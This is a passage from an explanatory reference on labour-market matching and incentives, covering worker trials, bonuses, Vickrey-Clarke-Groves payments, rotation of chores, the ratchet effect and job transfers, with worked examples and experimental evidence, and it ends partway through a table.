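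This is the same match, and the same revenue, that worker 1 achieved in the previous section by idling on task 2, but she no longer has to deceive anyone. The planner knows that she can complete six units of task 2 but can't use that knowledge under the rules to assign her to it. The match is also stable because worker 1 doesn't want to move to client 2, even though client 2 would much rather have her.

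The mechanism can still help here. Worker 1 doesn't waste a trial, which matters if trials are long or people are impatient, and the planner has an accurate record for setting pay. When workers' preferences agree with their comparative advantage, as in the three-task example, the planner also gets the right match. But in the case that made holding back a problem, the planner still loses revenue even though the workers no longer deceive.

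### When results depend on luck

So far, one trial has been enough to reveal what a worker can do. Ahuja and van der Schaar also consider noisy output, which depends partly on luck, and handle it with a longer assessment phase.

More trials help because luck tends to average out. Suppose one worker averages six units and another averages five, and each worker's results vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of two units (again, invented numbers, with normally distributed luck). After one trial each, the weaker worker is ahead 36 percent of the time. After ten trials she is ahead 13 percent of the time, and after thirty, less than 3 percent.

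A worker who knows her own preferences still has nothing to gain by holding back, even when trial results are noisy. Trying harder improves her result whatever her luck, and a better result never harms her under deferred acceptance. But if she judges her own ability from the same noisy results, she may rank the wrong task first.

In the two-worker example, more accurate measurement lowers expected revenue. Suppose luck affects only the trials. If worker 2 comes out ahead on task 1 by chance, client 1 keeps her and worker 1 has to take task 2. This assignment produces the most revenue. After one trial on each task, it happens 36 percent of the time, and expected revenue is about 10.6. After thirty trials on each task, the planner identifies worker 1 as the best worker for task 1 more reliably, so worker 1 gets the task she wants more often, and expected revenue falls to about 9.1.

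Longer trials also prolong the assessment phase, which matters outside a model where the early periods don't count. With ten tasks and thirty trials on each, the phase lasts 300 periods, or nearly six years for a firm that changes assignments weekly. If there are 100 tasks, even one trial of each takes such a firm 100 weeks.

This is especially awkward when workers don't stay long. *Matching while Learning* models a platform whose workers leave after a fixed number of jobs. The platform knows the types of jobs but not of workers, and it learns about each worker from the payoffs of the jobs it gives her. It aims for the highest steady rate of payoff, so the model counts any payoff lost by using a job to learn about a worker. However, the model leaves out strategic behaviour, so its workers never try to look worse than they are. Combining this kind of learning with strategic behaviour would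 be difficult, because workers have reasons to hold back for as long as the platform is learning about them.

### A bonus for task 2

The remaining loss in the two-worker example arises because worker 1 prefers task 1 at current pay rates. As the previous section showed, slightly more than 2.5 extra per period for task 2 would change her mind. Such extra pay for accepting an unwanted task is called a *compensating transfer*. Suppose client 2 offers it as a bonus to anyone who completes six units of task 2. Worker 1 now ranks task 2 first. Worker 2 can't complete six units, so she still asks for task 1. Both get their first choice, and revenue rises to 13.5.

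| Profit per period, before the bonus | Worker 1 on task 1, worker 2 idle on task 2 | Worker 1 on task 2, worker 2 on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4.5 | 4.375 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both clients | 4.5 | 7.375 |

The clients' joint profit rises by 2.875 before they pay the bonus and by a little under 0.375 after. Most of the gain goes to the workers. Worker 1 gets the bonus in place of the better task, and worker 2 gets a task worth doing.

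Client 2 could pay the bonus by itself, since it costs about 2.5 and brings in 3. Client 1 loses 0.125 by getting worker 2, so it might offer worker 1 up to that much to come back. To keep worker 1, client 2 would have to pay at least 2.625. With any bonus between 2.625 and 3, no worker and client could both do better by making their own arrangement.

The mechanism's stability therefore depends on the pay rule. No group can gain by changing its effort or its lists, but under the original rates client 2 and worker 1 could both gain by privately agreeing that she take task 2 for an extra 2.7. A firm can forbid such deals among its own departments, but a platform would find it harder to stop a client from paying a favourite worker on the side. In this example, the platform would also have little reason to try.

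Clients and workers may find a suitable price by themselves. *The Evolution of Core Stability in Decentralized Matching Markets* models a market in which people adjust their bids and offers by simple rules, knowing very little about everyone else. A "Matchmaker" brings together those whose bids and offers are mutually profitable, without knowing which matches are best. The market still moves towards outcomes that are efficient and stable, which suggests that a planner need not calculate every bonus. But the result depends on people following the simple rules, and a worker who realized that her reluctance was driving up the bonus might hold out for more.

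### What the planner would have to know

A planner who wants to set the bonus directly needs to know how much worker 1 prefers task 1. The trials show how much each task would pay her, but not how tiring she finds it. Her list ranks the tasks without showing how strongly she prefers one to another.

The planner could ask her to name a price, but she would have good reason to exaggerate. If she asked for 2.8 and the planner believed her, the clients would still be slightly better off paying it than leaving her on task 1.

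The planner could instead estimate the difference from worker 1's trial results, but this would again give her a reason to hold back. Suppose the planner somehow knows the cost of full effort on each task and sets the bonus to make up the difference. If worker 1 completes 5.9 units of task 2 in the trial instead of six, the task appears to pay her about 0.1 less than it would, so the planner offers her about 0.1 more. To avoid this, the planner has to fix the bonus before the trials or base it on something other than her own results.

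A planner also can't easily tell whether a bonus is worth paying. The gain of 2.875 comes almost entirely from worker 2, who would stop working if she had to do task 2. The trial record doesn't show this, because she completed four units of task 2 during the trial. A planner who expected her to keep producing four units would put the clients' joint profit at 7.167 with worker 1 on task 1 and 7.375 with worker 1 on task 2. The bonus would then appear to cost 2.5 and bring in only 0.21, so a sensible planner would reject it. To see its real value, the planner also has to know how tiring worker 2 finds task 2.

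### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

One way to get this information is to pay people so that they lose nothing by revealing it. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do this by giving each person whatever their participation adds to the total value.

The relevant total here is surplus, the value a worker produces minus the cost of her effort. Workers report how tiring they find each task, and the planner combines these reports with the trial results.

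| Surplus at full effort | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Worker 2 | 6.5 | 2 |

The planner chooses the assignment with the highest total surplus, which puts worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 1, for 10.5. Each worker then receives

pay = value she produces + surplus of the other worker − surplus the other worker could produce alone

Worker 1 produces 6. Worker 2's surplus is 6.5 and would be the same without worker 1, since worker 2 would still do task 1. So worker 1's pay is 6, which leaves her with 4 after effort. Worker 2 produces 7.5. Worker 1's surplus is 4 but would be 8 without worker 2, because worker 1 could then do task 1. Worker 2's pay is therefore 7.5 minus the difference of 4, or 3.5, which leaves her with 2.5 after effort.

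Suppose worker 1 idles in the trial on task 2, or exaggerates how tiring it is, and gets task 1. She produces 9, and worker 2's surplus on task 2 is 2, so her pay is 9 + 2 − 6.5 = 4.5. Subtracting 1 for her effort leaves her with 3.5, instead of the 4 she would get by being honest. Nothing she does changes the deduction of 6.5, so she gains only by increasing the total surplus. She also has reason to work hard after the match, because each extra unit of value she produces raises her pay by one unit. The payments therefore work for hidden effort as well as hidden ability, as long as the planner can observe output.

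So Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments could supply the right transfer in this example, without the planner knowing in advance how either worker feels about the tasks. But they are expensive for the clients, who keep 4 out of 13.5 while the workers receive 9.5. Under the original pay rule, the clients kept 4.5 even with worker 2 idle, so clients who cared only about profit would prefer the bad match.

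The planner could charge each worker a flat fee to take part, which would not affect the worker's incentives once she had joined. A fee of 1 each would raise the clients' share to 6. But worker 1 would leave if the fee were above 4, and worker 2 would leave if it were above 2.5, and the planner doesn't know these limits beforehand.

The cost is higher still if clients also have private information about what their tasks are worth to them. To get honest reports from everyone, the planner would also have to give each client what it adds to the total, which is 6.5 for client 1 and 2.5 for client 2. Adding the workers' 4 and 2.5 brings the sum to 15.5. The match creates a surplus of only 10.5, so someone outside the market would have to contribute 5 every period.

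The payments also let workers help each other by holding back. Worker 2's pay depends on how much better worker 1 could have done without her, which depends on how good worker 1 looks on task 1. If worker 1 idles in her trial on task 1, the planner believes that worker 1 could produce a surplus of only 4 without worker 2, rather than 8. Worker 2's pay then rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Worker 1 still gets task 2 and is still left with 4, so in the long run she loses nothing by helping. The assignment remains the best possible, but the workers now receive all 13.5 of the value they produce, leaving nothing for the clients.

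## Rules that make the next assignment a reward for output

A planner can use bonuses to get a worker to take a task she would rather avoid, but this requires money and a rough idea of how much she dislikes the task. The planner can also use the next assignment as the reward. If good work today leads to a task she wants tomorrow, the worker has a reason to do her best and none to hold back. This works both for a firm with many tasks of different quality and for a manager with a single chore that nobody wants, though the two need different rules.

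### Ranking workers by their last result

Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2016), in *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard and Endogenous Matching in a Dynamic Assignment Model*, consider a firm with a very large number of workers and equally many tasks. The firm sees how good each task is and what each worker produces, but not her ability or her effort. Output is a product:

output = effort × worker's productivity × quality of the task

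The firm pays every worker the same share λ of her output and keeps the rest. After each period, it ranks the workers by their output in that period alone. It then assigns the next period's tasks in that order, with the best task going to the top producer.

Extra effort is more burdensome the harder someone is already working, but a given level of effort is equally burdensome for a worker on every task. A better task therefore lets her produce and earn more with the same effort.

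Van der Schaar and colleagues prove that there is exactly one steady state, as long as even the worst worker can produce something on the worst task. In a steady state, each worker's output and task stay the same from period to period, and no worker could do better with any other plan. The resulting matching is assortative, with better workers on better tasks, even though the firm never learns anyone's ability directly.

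### How much harder people work

In their simplest example, w is a worker's rank between 0 and 1, so the worker at 0.8 is better than 80 percent of her colleagues. Each worker's productivity equals her rank, task qualities are spread over the same range, and an effort of e lowers a worker's payoff by e². In the steady state, worker w has the task of quality w and produces a · w⁴, where a is the same for everyone.

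To find a, consider what happens if she produces slightly more than usual in one period. Each extra unit costs her 2a in effort and earns her λ in pay. It also gets her a slightly better task in the next period, where she can produce her usual output with less effort, a saving of a/2 per extra unit. In the steady state the net cost today must equal the discounted saving tomorrow:

2a − λ = δa/2, which gives a = 2λ/(4 − δ)

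If output had no effect on assignments, the saving would disappear and a would be λ/2. Ranking therefore multiplies everyone's output by 4/(4 − δ). The increase is 14 percent at δ = 0.5, 29 percent at δ = 0.9 and close to a third for very patient workers.

With very patient workers and λ at one half, the best share for the firm under any of the first three rules below, profits per period are:

| Rule | Firm's profit |
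|---|---|
| Random assignment | 1/72 |
| Best worker on best task, with everyone choosing effort for today's pay alone | 1/40 |
| Ranking by last output | 1/30 |
| Full knowledge of ability, with pay set individually | 1/20 |

In the model, the profits come in this order for any pay share and any level of worker patience. A firm that doesn't know its workers' abilities can earn more than one that knows them and sorts people perfectly. This is because the well-informed firm in the second row gives workers no reason to care about their rank, so they work only as hard as today's pay makes worthwhile. In this example, 4/7 of the gain over random assignment comes from better sorting and 3/7 from harder work.

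The workers pay for part of this. With the same numbers, each of them is about 11 percent worse off than in the second row, because they all have the same tasks as before and work harder to keep them. Compared with random assignment, only workers above about 0.61 gain. The firm's extra profit does exceed what workers lose relative to perfect sorting. (These comparisons of workers' payoffs are this reference's own.)

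### Why nobody holds back

A worker in the steady state works harder than today's pay justifies, so she could gain today by easing off. For example, with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the worker at 0.8 normally has a payoff of 23.4 a period, in thousandths of a unit. If she chose her effort for today's pay alone, she would get 25.6. But she would then drop to the task at about 0.75, and regaining her place would take so much effort in the next period that her payoff would be only 17.6. She would gain 2.2 now and lose 5.8 a period later, so easing off isn't worth it.

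The worker is tempted only by ordinary shirking. She would hold back strategically only if producing less could get her a later task she likes better, and there is no such task here. By the test in the opening section, V(high) exceeds V(low) for every worker.

The full proof has to rule out more elaborate plans, such as producing less for several periods and then raising output again. Van der Schaar and colleagues first check that nobody would gain by permanently copying the output of a better or worse colleague. They then show that a worker cannot gain by temporarily changing her output and later returning to its usual level. Producing less than the worst worker is never worthwhile, since she would lose more in pay than she saved in effort and still get the worst task.

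The result depends on two assumptions: ability has a single dimension, and all workers want the same tasks. Without them, a worker's comparative advantage can be in a task they don't prefer, as it is for worker 1 in the two-worker example, and "the best worker" no longer has a single meaning.

Ranking would also treat those two workers rather arbitrarily. Suppose worker 1 starts on task 2 and worker 2 on task 1. If the planner ranks them by the value they produce, worker 2 keeps task 1, with 7.5 against 6, and revenue remains at 13.5. If the planner counts units, worker 1 ranks first, with 6 against 5, and moves to task 1. Worker 2 then idles on task 2, and revenue falls to 9. If worker 1 had started on task 1, she would have kept it under either measure. A good task makes it easier to produce the output needed to keep it, so which task people start on can matter a great deal when there is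 a limit to what they can produce.

In the ranking model, a misplaced worker can always climb by trying hard enough, because effort has no upper limit. But the model starts with everyone already on the right task, and van der Schaar and colleagues do not explain how a firm would get there. A firm with new recruits might still need an assessment phase, though the recruits would at least not want to look bad during it.

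### When random matching earns more

Giving the best tasks to the best workers doesn't always maximize output, even when everyone agrees on which tasks are best. Van der Schaar and colleagues warn that in more general settings a firm might do better to assign tasks at random. Which works better depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises.

A small version of their counterexample shows why. Two workers are equally productive, but effort costs one of them 25 percent more. One task has quality 1 and the other 0.8. Nobody can exceed an effort of 1, and the last stretch before that limit is extremely tiring. With suitable numbers, chosen here for illustration, the workers put in these efforts when they care only about today's pay:

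| | Better task | Worse task |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with the lower cost of effort | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Worker with the higher cost of effort | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The better task raises the first worker's effort by 0.14 and the second worker's by 0.19, because the first is closer to her limit. Total output is 0.828 if the first worker gets the better task and 0.838 if the second does, so assigning it by coin toss produces more on average than assortative matching.

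The loss in this counterexample is small, a little over one percent, and the example assumes workers who care little about the future. If they were more patient, the extra effort from competing for tasks might make up for the loss. But a planner who wants to use ranking has to consider who would respond most to a better task, as well as who is best.

### Couriers who earn better orders

Some delivery platforms also assign work based on past performance. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* describes the six measures the company uses to score couriers, including how many offers they accept, how many orders they complete and how often they arrive on time. Couriers with high scores get priority for the best-paying orders and, on average, shorter waits between offers.

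Unlike the firm in the model, DoorDash compares each courier with fixed thresholds, so one courier can move up without pushing another down. Priority is still worth less when more couriers have it. The score also includes willingness to accept the platform's offers, as well as output.

One reward is especially relevant to holding back. Some couriers in the second-highest tier can stop offers from one store for two weeks, and some in the top tier can block up to three stores. A courier who hates waiting at a particular restaurant can therefore avoid it by doing well. Couriers can also decline individual offers, but this lowers their acceptance rate.

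How much that matters depends on the weights. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* (2024) announced a trial version in which acceptance counted for 25 of 100 points and the top tier began at 75. A courier with full marks on everything else could therefore reach the top tier with no points for accepting offers. Under such weights, a courier who wants to avoid certain orders can refuse them and has little reason to deliver them badly.

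### An unpleasant task and no money

Better orders are a good reward, but many workplaces also have a chore that somebody must do and that leads to nothing better. Ji and Vong show how a manager can get people to do it well by rewarding them with time off from it.

While one worker has the chore, the others rest, and each of them gets a payoff of r. The worker with the chore gets nothing if he makes an effort and s if he shirks. As in the opening section, p and q are the chances of a good result with and without effort. He makes the effort only if a good result raises his average future payoff by at least (1 − δ)s / [δ(p − q)].

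The manager can't improve everyone's future at once, however. If all the workers make an effort when their turn comes, one person gets nothing each period and the other n − 1 get r. So whatever has happened so far,

sum of all the workers' average future payoffs = (n − 1)r

If one worker gets a longer rest from the chore, someone else has to do more of it and may become less willing to work. If there is only one worker, no one can relieve him, so the manager has no reward to offer.

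Ji and Vong find a rule that induces effort in every period whenever any rule can. No other kind of rule works in all the same circumstances. The manager keeps a worker on the chore until the worker produces a good result, then lets him rest until every other worker has taken a turn and produced one too. The manager chooses the order for the first round, and later rounds follow it. Under this rule, the colleagues who left streaks on the wine glasses would have kept polishing until the glasses were clean.

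The proof depends on making the difference between success and failure as large as possible. The worst outcome for the worker is having to continue the chore immediately. The manager's best reward is the longest rest that leaves the others willing to work. A longer rest would force another worker to take a second turn early, which would reduce that worker's reward.

It also explains why more complicated rules do worse. If a good result gives the worker only a chance of relief, he gains less from succeeding. If the manager compares workers' scores, each worker's next assignment depends partly on other people's luck, which is no evidence of whether he tried. Taking turns regardless of results gives him no reason to try.

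### The rule with two workers

Suppose that resting is worth 4 and shirking 1, that effort succeeds 80 percent of the time and shirking 30 percent, and that δ is 0.9. (These numbers are this reference's own, as are the results below that rest on them.)

If both workers always make an effort, the total discounted value of the future is 18.7 for the one doing the chore and 21.3 for the one resting, so relief from the chore is worth 2.6. A worker who shirks gains 1 today but lowers his chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, he expects to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.6, or about 1.17, so he does better to make the effort.

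If resting were worth only 3, relief would be worth 1.95 and he would expect to lose just 0.88 by shirking. He would then shirk. In general, the rule works with two workers when

r/s ≥ (1 − δ + 2δp) / [δ(p − q)]

With these numbers, resting has to be worth at least 3.42 times as much as shirking.

A larger team makes this easier, because each success earns a longer rest. The minimum falls to 2.57 with three workers and 1.92 with ten. A worker's own result alone decides whether he gets his rest, so adding workers doesn't reduce his chance of getting it. In many other contests, more competitors make people give up because each has a smaller chance of winning.

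The manager also gains by making time off from the chore more pleasant, for instance by keeping other small duties away from people who have just finished their turn. If they come back to a lot of paperwork, they get little reward for having done the chore well.

### Equal workers with unequal workloads

The rule can treat equally good workers differently. Suppose three workers each succeed at the first attempt. Their records are identical, but the one who went first must now go again, and the one who went last is behind both colleagues. With the numbers above, their discounted shares of the future work are about 38, 33 and 29 percent, in the order they went.

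The gap comes entirely from timing. Over a long run, each worker does the chore a third of the time, and the more patient the workers are, the less it matters who goes next. At δ = 0.99, the first and last workers' shares differ by less than one percentage point. The arrangement may still seem unfair to a worker who has just matched a colleague's result but is ahead of him in the queue.

Ji and Vong also describe a fairer rule for two workers. The manager looks only at each worker's latest result and gives the chore to whoever did worse, or picks at random if their results were the same. Two workers with the same record therefore always have the same prospects.

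Equal treatment makes the reward smaller, because a worker who has just succeeded may have to go straight back to the chore. In the example, resting must then be worth at least 3.64 times as much as shirking, up from 3.42 times. It is worth 4 times as much, so the manager can treat workers equally and still get effort. He would have to choose between the two only if the ratio were between 3.42 and 3.64.

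The result is similar for larger teams. Suppose the manager relieves a worker after a good result but draws the next one at random from the others instead of following a fixed order. The minimum rises from 2.57 to 2.62 with three workers and from 1.92 to 2 with ten. At least for these numbers, the fixed order adds little, and most of the incentive comes from tying relief to a good result.

A manager who wants more effort without more inequality can try to make shirking less enjoyable or easier to detect, perhaps with activity logs. Ji and Vong find that neither changes the gaps between workers' payoffs, because nobody shirks under the rule. Making time off more valuable, however, widens the gaps.

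### Whether detecting effort better can backfire

Ji and Vong find that raising p, the chance that effort succeeds, can reduce the "scope" for getting workers to make an effort. If everyone succeeds more often, the chore passes from worker to worker faster and each rest is shorter. They conclude that giving workers more discretion, so that their effort has more effect, may backfire.

Their measure of scope is the value of relief minus the least value that would induce effort. This margin can shrink as p rises. If resting is worth 10 in the two-worker example, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the value of relief from 6.49 to 5.81 and the minimum from 2.22 to 1.85, so the margin falls from 4.27 to 3.96.

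The rule still works, and for a wider range of values of r and s, because the right side of the condition for two workers always falls as p rises. In the example, the minimum r/s drops from 3.42 to 3.19. A shirker's expected loss grows from 2.92 to 3.14 because effort now makes more difference to the result.

The same holds for a team of any size. Shorter rests make relief less valuable, but never by enough to cancel the greater influence of effort on results. If the rule works at one value of p, it also works at every higher value, provided nothing else changes. (This check of the condition is original to this reference.) A manager therefore has no reason on these grounds to keep effort ineffective, though a smaller margin might be a concern if relief could suddenly lose some of its value.

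### When everyone wants the task

The manager reverses the rule for a task that workers want. A worker keeps the task after a good result and loses it after a bad one. He gets it back only after every other worker has had it and produced a bad result.

Keeping a desirable task is a stronger incentive than escaping a chore. If two workers each succeed 80 percent of the time, a worker who loses a desirable task waits an average of five periods for the other to fail. A worker who escapes a chore rests for an average of only 1.25 periods before the other succeeds. Having the desirable task has to be worth only about 1.02 times as much as shirking, compared with the 3.42 needed for the chore. A higher p also lengthens the wait for a desirable task, so better detection of effort increases even the margin.

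Inequality also grows, because one worker may keep the good task for a long time while an equally able colleague waits for him to have bad luck.

A manager who has both kinds of task can use both rules if the tasks come up one at a time. Ji and Vong show that no single rule is best in all circumstances when two workers do the tasks at once. The workers may both succeed or both fail, and they can't both have the longest rest or both take the chore next. The right mix of rewards then depends on how closely results track effort on each task, which the manager would have to know.

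### Giving the chore to whoever does it best

Many managers do the reverse of what Ji and Vong recommend. Quartz describes a manager who needed someone to take notes at an important weekly meeting. Two people could do it well and didn't seem to mind, and she tended to pick the one with a reputation for helping out.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns how keen or disciplined people seem, rather than how skilled they are. Bae and Woolley (2026), in *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees*, found that managers give extra work to people who appear to enjoy their jobs, partly because they expect them to enjoy the extra work too. In one of the experiments, 55 percent of managers gave extra tasks to whichever of two employees seemed more motivated (Northeastern Global News, *The downside of managers relying too heavily on 'intrinsically motivated' workers*,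 2026), which is only slightly more than chance would produce.

The result was clearer in a laboratory version, where two people competed for a $5 bonus by entering data and a third, acting as manager, had to move one of them to another task. Seventy-four percent of managers chose whoever had reported more enjoyment, although they knew this would hurt that person's chances of winning. Only about 30 percent of the more motivated workers won the bonus.

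A reputation for self-control attracts work in the same way. *The burden of responsibility* (Koval and colleagues, 2015) found that people assigned more work to those with high self-control and thought the work took them less effort. According to *Research Shows Being a Go-Getter Comes at a Cost*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the disciplined workers felt the task took as much effort as others did. In a separate study of 403 employees, those who rated their own self-control highly felt more burdened, but their supervisors and colleagues didn't notice.

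These findings suggest that holding back isn't always the best way to avoid extra work. In the study of managers' own employees, managers still preferred to give extra work to the keener employee after Bae and Woolley took performance into account. An employee who wants fewer extra tasks from such a manager might do better to look bored than to produce less. But when the manager does go by results, shirking both saves the worker effort and improves his chance of avoiding extra work.

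Bae and Woolley suggest, among other remedies, keeping a running tally of who has done which extra tasks, according to Northeastern Global News. This would spread the work more evenly, but a tally that counts every turn, good or bad, gives nobody a reason to do the chore well. If the manager counts only turns that end in a good result, and always picks the person with the fewest of them, the tally comes close to Ji and Vong's rule.

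Managers do have a sensible reason for picking the best person, which is that somebody else would do the job worse. Suppose the better of two workers succeeds 80 percent of the time with effort and the other 60 percent, and shirking lowers either one's chance by 50 percentage points. With resting worth 4, shirking worth 1 and δ at 0.9, both still make an effort under Ji and Vong's rule. The weaker worker takes longer to earn his relief and so has the chore 57 percent of the time. The chore gets done well in about 69 percent of periods. That is worse than the 80 percent the manager could get from the better worker if she always tried. But if she has the chore permanently, she has no reason to try, and the figure is 30 percent. (The example is this reference's own.)

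All this assumes that the manager knows what each worker can do. Ji and Vong point out that the threat of keeping someone on the chore is weaker if he may be incapable of doing it, and they leave that case to future research. Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure that a worker is capable, and that a capable worker who tries succeeds 80 percent of the time while an incapable one never does. If the manager assumes that the worker tried, one failure lowers her confidence to 64 percent and a second lowers it to 26 percent. After the first failure, a colleague with no record already looks like the better choice, and she will be tempted to switch. A capable worker who expects this can get rid of the chore by failing at it.

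## Job transfers in Soviet enterprises and the ratchet effect

A worker who expects to keep the same job can still gain by holding back if good results make that job harder. Soviet planners based a factory's next target on what it had just produced, so a manager who beat her target earned a bonus and then faced a higher target. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, models the manager's choice between a higher reward now and a more ambitious target later. Lecture notes by Grigoriadis, citing Joseph Berliner, add that managers got no bonus if they fell short and that targets moved "always up, never down". A manager's safest course was to beat the plan slightly and hide the factory's spare capacity.

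Soviet reformers knew about this ratchet effect. The *Liberman Proposal*, a reform plan from the 1960s, argued that enterprises know their own reserves best, but that to use them, they should not have to fear that by working well they will "put themselves in a difficult position in the following year". Private firms have the same problem. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an American tyre worker from a 1931 book. The worker's department had raised its piece-rate earnings to $12 a day. The company immediately cut the rate, and the workers then took care not to earn more than $7.

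### Moving the manager before the target rises

Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people between jobs, although this wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. Ickes and Samuelson (1987) offer an explanation in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*. The employer doesn't know how productive each job is, and workers in productive jobs hide this by producing little. If the employer regularly moves people, a worker's current output no longer affects her future terms, so she has no reason to hide how productive her job is.

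Suppose a manager can produce 10 units a year, or hold back and produce 6. (The example and the calculations based on it are this report's own.) Producing 10 earns her an extra bonus of 4 this year but raises next year's target, which costs her 5. If she stays, producing 10 loses her 1 overall, so she holds back unless she discounts the future heavily (a discount factor δ below 0.8). If she knows that the planner will move her at the end of the year, she produces 10, because she keeps the bonus and her successor faces the harder target.

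Yearly transfers gain the planner the 4 units that managers would otherwise withhold, but they also put inexperienced managers in charge. If a newcomer produces 2 units less in her first year than someone who knows the plant, transfers raise output from 6 to 8. They raise output here as long as inexperience reduces it by less than 4 units. Transfers suit jobs that people learn quickly and whose potential output is hard to judge from outside.

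The planner needs to move only slightly more than a fifth of managers each year, chosen at random. If each manager has a probability m of moving, producing 10 costs her 5(1 − m) on average, which is less than her bonus of 4 when m is above 0.2. With just over a fifth moving, average output would be almost 9.6. Morita and Mori (2024), in *The ratchet effect and the probability of proceeding to the next stage*, found in an experiment that people held back less when the next stage was not certain to happen.

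### Why transfers are hard to sustain

Once a manager has produced 10, the planner would rather keep her, because a newcomer would produce 2 less. A manager who expects the planner to cancel her transfer will deliberately produce less, so the planner has to commit to transfers in advance.

Wei (2020), in *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect*, tested job rotation in the laboratory. Workers held back less when they knew they would have to change jobs. They also held back less when the employer could choose to move them at a cost, which theory had not predicted. Perhaps the workers expected employers to use this option more often than a purely self-interested employer would.

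A planner who could promise never to raise the target wouldn't need transfers, but such promises are easy to evade. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) point out that a firm can give the job to a new worker at a lower rate, or move the old worker to a job with a new pay scheme. So although transfers can protect workers from a harder target, a firm can also use them to evade a promise not to raise it.

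Transfers don't remove the harder targets either. In the example, every manager arrives at a plant where her predecessor produced 10, and she loses 5 whatever she does. Even with her bonus of 4, she is 1 a year worse off than if all the managers had held back. If other employers wanted her, she might leave. Charness and colleagues describe Ickes and Samuelson's result as one for employers with market power, who have less reason to worry about managers leaving. If targets never come down, a manager who expects to return to a plant still has a reason to hold back output there.

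A manager who is about to leave may also be tempted to exaggerate her results. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that Chinese cities exaggerate their economic performance more as their top official's first term goes on, and most in its final year. The paper attributes this to competition for promotion, but the timing is also consistent with officials exaggerating more when a successor will inherit the target.

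Transfers can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. *Costs of Job Rotation*, which examines bank loan officers, describes two opposing effects. An officer may behave better if her successor could discover what she has hidden. But if nobody can verify the information, the bank can't tell which officer is to blame for poor results, and officers shirk.

### Secrets about the job and secrets about the worker

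Transfers work when high output shows what the plant can produce, because the manager leaves the plant behind. If high output instead shows that she is unusually able, her next superior can look up her record and set her a demanding target from the start. In the example, she would lose the 5 wherever she went, so she would hold back even if she knew she was moving. Each plant would then produce 4 instead of 6, because its manager would be inexperienced and holding back.

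High output often reveals something about both the job and the worker. If less than 4 of the 5 follows her to the next job, she still does better to produce 10. Transfers can therefore help even when the planner learns a lot about her, as long as enough of the information is about the plant.

In the earlier two-worker example, worker 1's private information is how well she can do task 2, and she keeps that information when she changes jobs. Swapping the workers' tasks every period stopped her from holding back because the planner ignored results. Under Ickes and Samuelson's transfers, the planner can still use results to set each plant's target.

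When a worker is hiding her ability, outside offers can take the place of transfers. An able worker is worth more to other firms too, so her employer can't impose much harsher terms without losing her. Outside offers don't help if she is hiding how much the plant can produce, because the plant's capacity doesn't raise her value to other firms.

Charness and colleagues tested the effect of competition in a laboratory in France with 159 participants. Some played firms, others played able workers, and a computer played the less able workers. A firm rented a food stand to a worker for one week at a low fee, saw whether the worker's output was high or low, and then chose a low or high fee for the next two weeks. An able worker earned 69 in total after producing a lot in the first week and then facing the high fee, compared with 92.5 after producing little and then getting the low fee.

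Without competition, able workers chose low output in 61 percent of first weeks. When the same people played a version that ended after one week, the figure was 4 percent. They had good reason to hold back in the longer version, because firms charged the high fee after 92.5 percent of high outputs. The 61 percent comes from only 14 people, of whom nine hid their ability most of the time and four never did.

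When two firms competed for each worker, every able worker produced the high output. When two workers competed for each firm, 88 percent of first-week outputs were high, even though the firms still charged the high fee to almost everyone who had produced a lot. Workers couldn't count on staying with a firm, so they had less to gain by hiding their ability from it. A transfer could therefore also keep a worker's ability hidden, if the new superior can't see the worker's record.

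Rotation has a different effect on workers who want to appear capable, like those in Holmstrom's model. Hakenes and Katolnik (2017), in *On the incentive effects of job rotation*, argue that an employee works hardest at the start, when the firm knows least about her. A new job can create new uncertainty about her ability, which gives her another reason to impress. But frequent moves leave her less time to benefit from her reputation, so the firm should move her neither too often nor too rarely.

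### Tree planters on short and long blocks

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran a field experiment in which the hidden information was the difficulty of the job. A tree-planting firm pays its workers per tree, with a higher rate for steep or rocky ground. In June 2010 the manager told planters that he hadn't had time to inspect a block of land. They would start at 16 cents a tree, and he would raise the rate if, after two or three days, they were planting less than they had on a similar block. He had actually chosen blocks with matching conditions, and the planters didn't know they were in an experiment.

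He did this on two blocks. After the trial, the planters had about four days left to earn a higher rate on the smaller block and expected about seven on the larger one. The smaller block therefore resembles a job from which the firm soon transfers its workers, so the planters should have held back less there.

They did. After adjusting for weather, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that each planter planted 266 fewer trees a day during the trial on the short block and 572 fewer on the long one. They put these declines at 15 and 39.6 percent. The second figure is too high, because they divide by the constant in their regression. Compared with the 1,821 trees a day that planters averaged on the matching block, the decline is about 31 percent, which is still twice as large as on the short block. (This recalculation is this reference's own.)

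The time remaining may not explain the whole difference. The short block had 15 planters and the long one 8, and a larger crew finds it harder to agree on holding back. The result for the short block also depends heavily on the weather adjustment. Without it, the decline was only 6 percent and not statistically significant.

The higher rate also applied to trees planted during the trial, so a planter who left as soon as the trial ended could still have gained by holding back. To remove the motive completely, the firm would have had to move the planters quickly and apply the new rate only to later work.

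After the manager raised the rate to 20 cents, output recovered on both blocks but stayed lower on the long block than on the matching block. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have been afraid to reveal that they had misled the firm.

### How much output firms lose

Cardella and Depew had students stuff envelopes for two ten-minute periods, starting at 20 cents apiece. Some kept that rate throughout. For others, the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. In two other versions, the rate fell for a whole group of seven if at least four of them completed more than 29.

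| What decided the second-period rate | Average first-period output | Share completing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate was fixed | 34.6 | 24% |
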